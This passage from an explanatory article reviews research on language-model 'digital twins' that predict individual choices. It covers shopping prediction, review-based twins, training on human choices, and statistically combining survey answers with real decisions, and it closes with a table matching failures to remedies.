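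Much of this success seems to depend on one strong clue, evidence in the prompt about similar products. In a series of harder tests, the model was close to chance without this evidence, right about 60% of the time when given the names of similar products, and right 95.9% of the time when given a single clear line about similarity. A simple rule that customers buy things like those they bought before could use the same clue, but the main tests compare the model only with other language models.

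The model also did worse than GPT-5.5 at telling a customer's real shopping trip from a decoy, a test that depended more on knowing the individual. It chose correctly 68.9% of the time, compared with 81.2% for GPT-5.5. Modecrua and colleagues suggest this may be because they adapted the model to groups of customers rather than to each person.

Its results in other shops are mixed. On the shopping site Lazada, it ranked customers by how likely they were to redeem a voucher. Without any training on Lazada's data, it ranked a customer who redeemed one above a customer who didn't 77% of the time, better than GPT-5.5, and further training raised this to 83%. On data from Shopee, another site, GPT-5.5 did better, scoring 83% to its 65%. A model evidently learns something from purchase records that carries over to other shops, but a builder can't assume that it will carry over to a particular one.

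A builder without purchase records might use what people write about products. In *Your Reviews Replicate You*, Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026) built twins of 200 active members of a Reddit forum about computer monitors, using up to 1,000 posts and comments from each. Before a twin answers a question, software searches that member's posts for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The researchers consulted a planning manager at a monitor company about which features to study.

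The test used 163 later reviews in which someone compared two versions of a feature and said which they preferred. The twin received only posts from before the review and had to predict which version the reviewer preferred. The study reports 87.73% accuracy, which would be 143 correct answers, but it also reports 149 correct answers, which would be 91.4%.

Either figure is high, and using earlier posts to predict later ones is a good design. But the reviews record what people said they preferred, and nobody checked which monitors they bought. Someone who complains about 4K screens in a review has probably done so before, so the twin may only have had to repeat an opinion from an earlier post. The only baseline for the 87.73% is the 50% expected from guessing, and a twin that always picked the more popular version might have scored well above 50%.

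### Training on human choices

Adding records to a prompt doesn't change the model's own tendencies, such as choosing too rationally, but training can. The best-known attempt to do this is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues made by training Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. Centaur seems an ideal base for digital twins because it has learned from what people do in experiments, including their mistakes.

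Peng and colleagues tested Centaur on the 19 studies in their mega-study. It was more accurate than the Llama model it was built on, but less accurate than GPT-4.1, which lacked Centaur's training on experiments. They suggest three reasons. Centaur had learned to answer one question at a time, while their surveys contained many. The new studies may have differed too much from the experiments it was trained on. It also had no training in using a description of a particular person. This last reason matters most for a twin, because a model can learn how people usually choose without learning how one person differs from the rest. All of these models are now old, so a version of Centaur built on a current model might do better.

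Training on the people being simulated doesn't guarantee success either. Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to fill in the Twin-2K-500 participants' original survey answers, then tested it on the new studies. The fine-tuned model did not significantly outperform ordinary GPT-4.1 and was worse at following formatting instructions.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts rather than showing it the right answers. The model tries each decision several times, receives a reward when an attempt matches what the person did, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. Shop-R1 and Customer-R1, two projects that Modecrua and colleagues cite, apply this method to online shopping, where prompted models had matched at most 11.86% of shoppers' actions in the Amazon test. In Modecrua and colleagues' own work, combining reinforcement learning with further fine-tuning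 raised accuracy at recognising real shopping trips from 54.6% to 68.9%, which was still below GPT-5.5's accuracy.

If 90% of visitors leave without buying, a model can get most of its reward by always predicting that they leave, so the reward needs careful design. Modecrua and colleagues counted correct predictions of "no" double because their model had to learn to turn products down. A shop whose model predicts too few purchases would instead have to give more weight to correctly predicted purchases.

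Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, leave the model as it is and use human choices to select its instructions. Instructions selected this way can fail in a new game. In their example, an instruction to offer a random amount between $6 and $9 may perfectly reproduce people's offers in a game where they share $20, but it makes no sense when there is only $5 to share. An instruction such as "you are self-interested but fair" could also fit the first game and still work in the second. Splitting the data from one game into training and test sets would not show which instruction is better, because both would pass.

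They therefore chose instructions using one game and tested them on others. In the first game, players ask for between 11 and 20 units of money, and earn a bonus if they ask for exactly one less than their opponent. Doing well depends on guessing how far ahead the opponent is thinking, so the instructions described players who reason to different depths. The researchers found the mix of these players that best matched a set of fewer than 200 human choices. Mixes based on historical figures or Myers–Briggs personality types sometimes also matched one version of the game, but failed on others.

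In the final test, 4,500 people played 1,500 games drawn at random from 883,320 new ones. In the average game, the simulated players assigned people's actual choices 1.54 times the probability that the same model assigned without the instructions. They also predicted those choices better than two standard methods from game theory. Both researchers have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, a company in this field, and Horton advises Anthropic. But they registered the experiments in advance, which limits their freedom to pick favourable results.

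These simulations predict how a population plays, so they would not show whether Dana asks for 19 or 17, but their method of checking is still useful for a twin. The rule "Dana declines dinners with clients" may fit all her evenings in March but does not help predict what she will do about a weekend conference. A builder who writes "Dana protects the times when her children are likely to talk" should test that rule on decisions about weekends and holidays before relying on it for the promotion.

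### Combining words and deeds statistically

Stated and real choices have complementary weaknesses. Researchers can ask about any job in a survey, but people exaggerate in their answers. Real choices have consequences, but the data may cover only one kind of job if that is all a firm has offered. Economists can combine the two sources by assuming that the same preferences drive both, but that each has its own bias and amount of noise.

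Suppose Dana's firm has so far offered jobs with three nights of travel a week and wants to know how many people would accept a job with one. It has these figures:

| Offer | Say they would accept | Accept when offered |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 more, three nights | 62% | 27% |
| $40,000 more, three nights | 73% | 50% |
| $20,000 more, one night | 77% | not yet offered |

Let V be the value of an offer, which rises with pay and falls with nights away. A simple model of the two sources, where p is the share who accept, is

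real choices: ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + V

survey answers: ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + s × V

The constants a and b allow for people being more willing in the survey than in life. The scale s is below 1 if the survey answers are noisier, because noise makes people seem less sensitive to what the job offers.

In the survey, the extra $20,000 raises the left-hand side from 0.49 to 0.99, an increase of about 0.5. In real choices, the left-hand side rises from −0.99 to 0, an increase of about 1.0. The money therefore has about half the effect in the survey that it has in real choices, so s is about 0.5. Cutting the travel to one night raises the survey figure from 0.49 to 1.21, an increase of 0.72. Dividing by 0.5 gives an expected increase of about 1.4 in real choices, from −0.99 to roughly 0.4, which corresponds to 60% of people accepting.

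Using the survey answers uncorrected would give 77%. Subtracting the 35 points by which people overstated their willingness in the first row would give 42%, because that correction doesn't account for survey answers changing less with the offer than real choices do. The model also implies that people value one fewer night a week at about $14,000 a year. This figure doesn't depend on s, because s scales the effects of pay and nights equally.

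The result depends on people trading pay against nights of travel the same way in surveys as in real choices. Preference reversals are a good reason to doubt this. The firm can't check it with these figures because its real offers never varied the travel. If it offers the new job to a few people and about 60% accept, the assumption becomes more credible. The same method could use twins' predictions in place of the survey answers, with their own bias and scale. It would correct the estimate of how many people accept, but it couldn't identify which people without data on individuals.

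In their study of retirement, Méango and colleagues make the weaker assumption that whatever affects both people's health and their decision to work also shows in their stated answers. There is some support for this in the data, since people who later fell ill had given themselves a lower chance of working in every scenario, including good health. The estimated effect of poor health on being out of work was 24 percentage points using stated answers, 15.8 using real choices alone, and 13.8 using both.

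The statements alone would therefore have been badly misleading, but adding them to the choices changed the estimate little. Adding them also made the estimate much less precise, raising its standard error from 1.5 points to 4.2, because only 879 people had provided both kinds of data. For people aged 60 to 65, the combined estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. A builder who already has good records of similar choices may gain little from this method. It is most useful when the survey covers options that nobody has yet been offered.

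### Better predictions of a worse likeness

The main risk of using people's actions is that a simulation learns their habits, constraints and lapses along with their values. It may then predict their choices better but give a less accurate picture of what they value. The retail model's profiles, for example, include repeat buying and use of promotions. A customer who always buys the discounted coffee may like it, may be short of money, or may never have considered the other coffees.

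Suppose that in 45 weeks out of 50, Ines works late and buys frozen dinners. In the other five, she gets home early and buys fresh food, which she would rather do every week. A twin that always predicts frozen dinners is right 90% of the time. One based only on her preference for cooking always predicts fresh food and is right 10% of the time. Training that rewards correct predictions will favour the first twin. That twin suits a shop ordering stock, but an assistant built on it would keep buying her frozen dinners after she moved to a job with shorter hours.

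If the record also includes when she left work, a twin can predict all 50 weeks correctly and is more likely to get her preference right. Builders should record the circumstances of each act, such as the price, the time available and who else had a say. They should also separately score the few occasions when a constraint lifted, because those barely affect the year's average.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

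| What goes wrong | What to try | When it won't be enough |
|---|---|---|
| The twin predicts worse with the full record than with a few relevant answers | Select evidence for each kind of decision, and test each piece by removing it | The record contains nothing about the conflict at stake |
| It knows what the person cares about but not which concern wins | Ask forced trade-offs, and ask about past sacrifices and what guided real choices | The person has never faced anything similar |
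| It repeats what the person says and misses what they do | Add dated records of behaviour, with the circumstances | The new situation differs greatly from those in the records |
| It chooses too rationally, or never leaves the shop empty-handed | Train the model on human choices, including decisions to do nothing | The model learns how people in general choose but not how this person differs |
| It fits one kind of decision and fails on the next | Choose instructions on one kind and check them on another | The two decisions involve different concerns |
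| It identifies the keener people but predicts too many acceptances | Combine stated and real choices, with a separate bias and scale for each | People make different trade-offs in surveys and in life |
| It predicts well until the person's circumstances change | Record constraints, and test on occasions when they lifted | The constraint has never lifted |
| It predicts lapses that the person regrets | Keep them in forecasts, but have an assistant ask before acting on them | The person's own verdict keeps changing |
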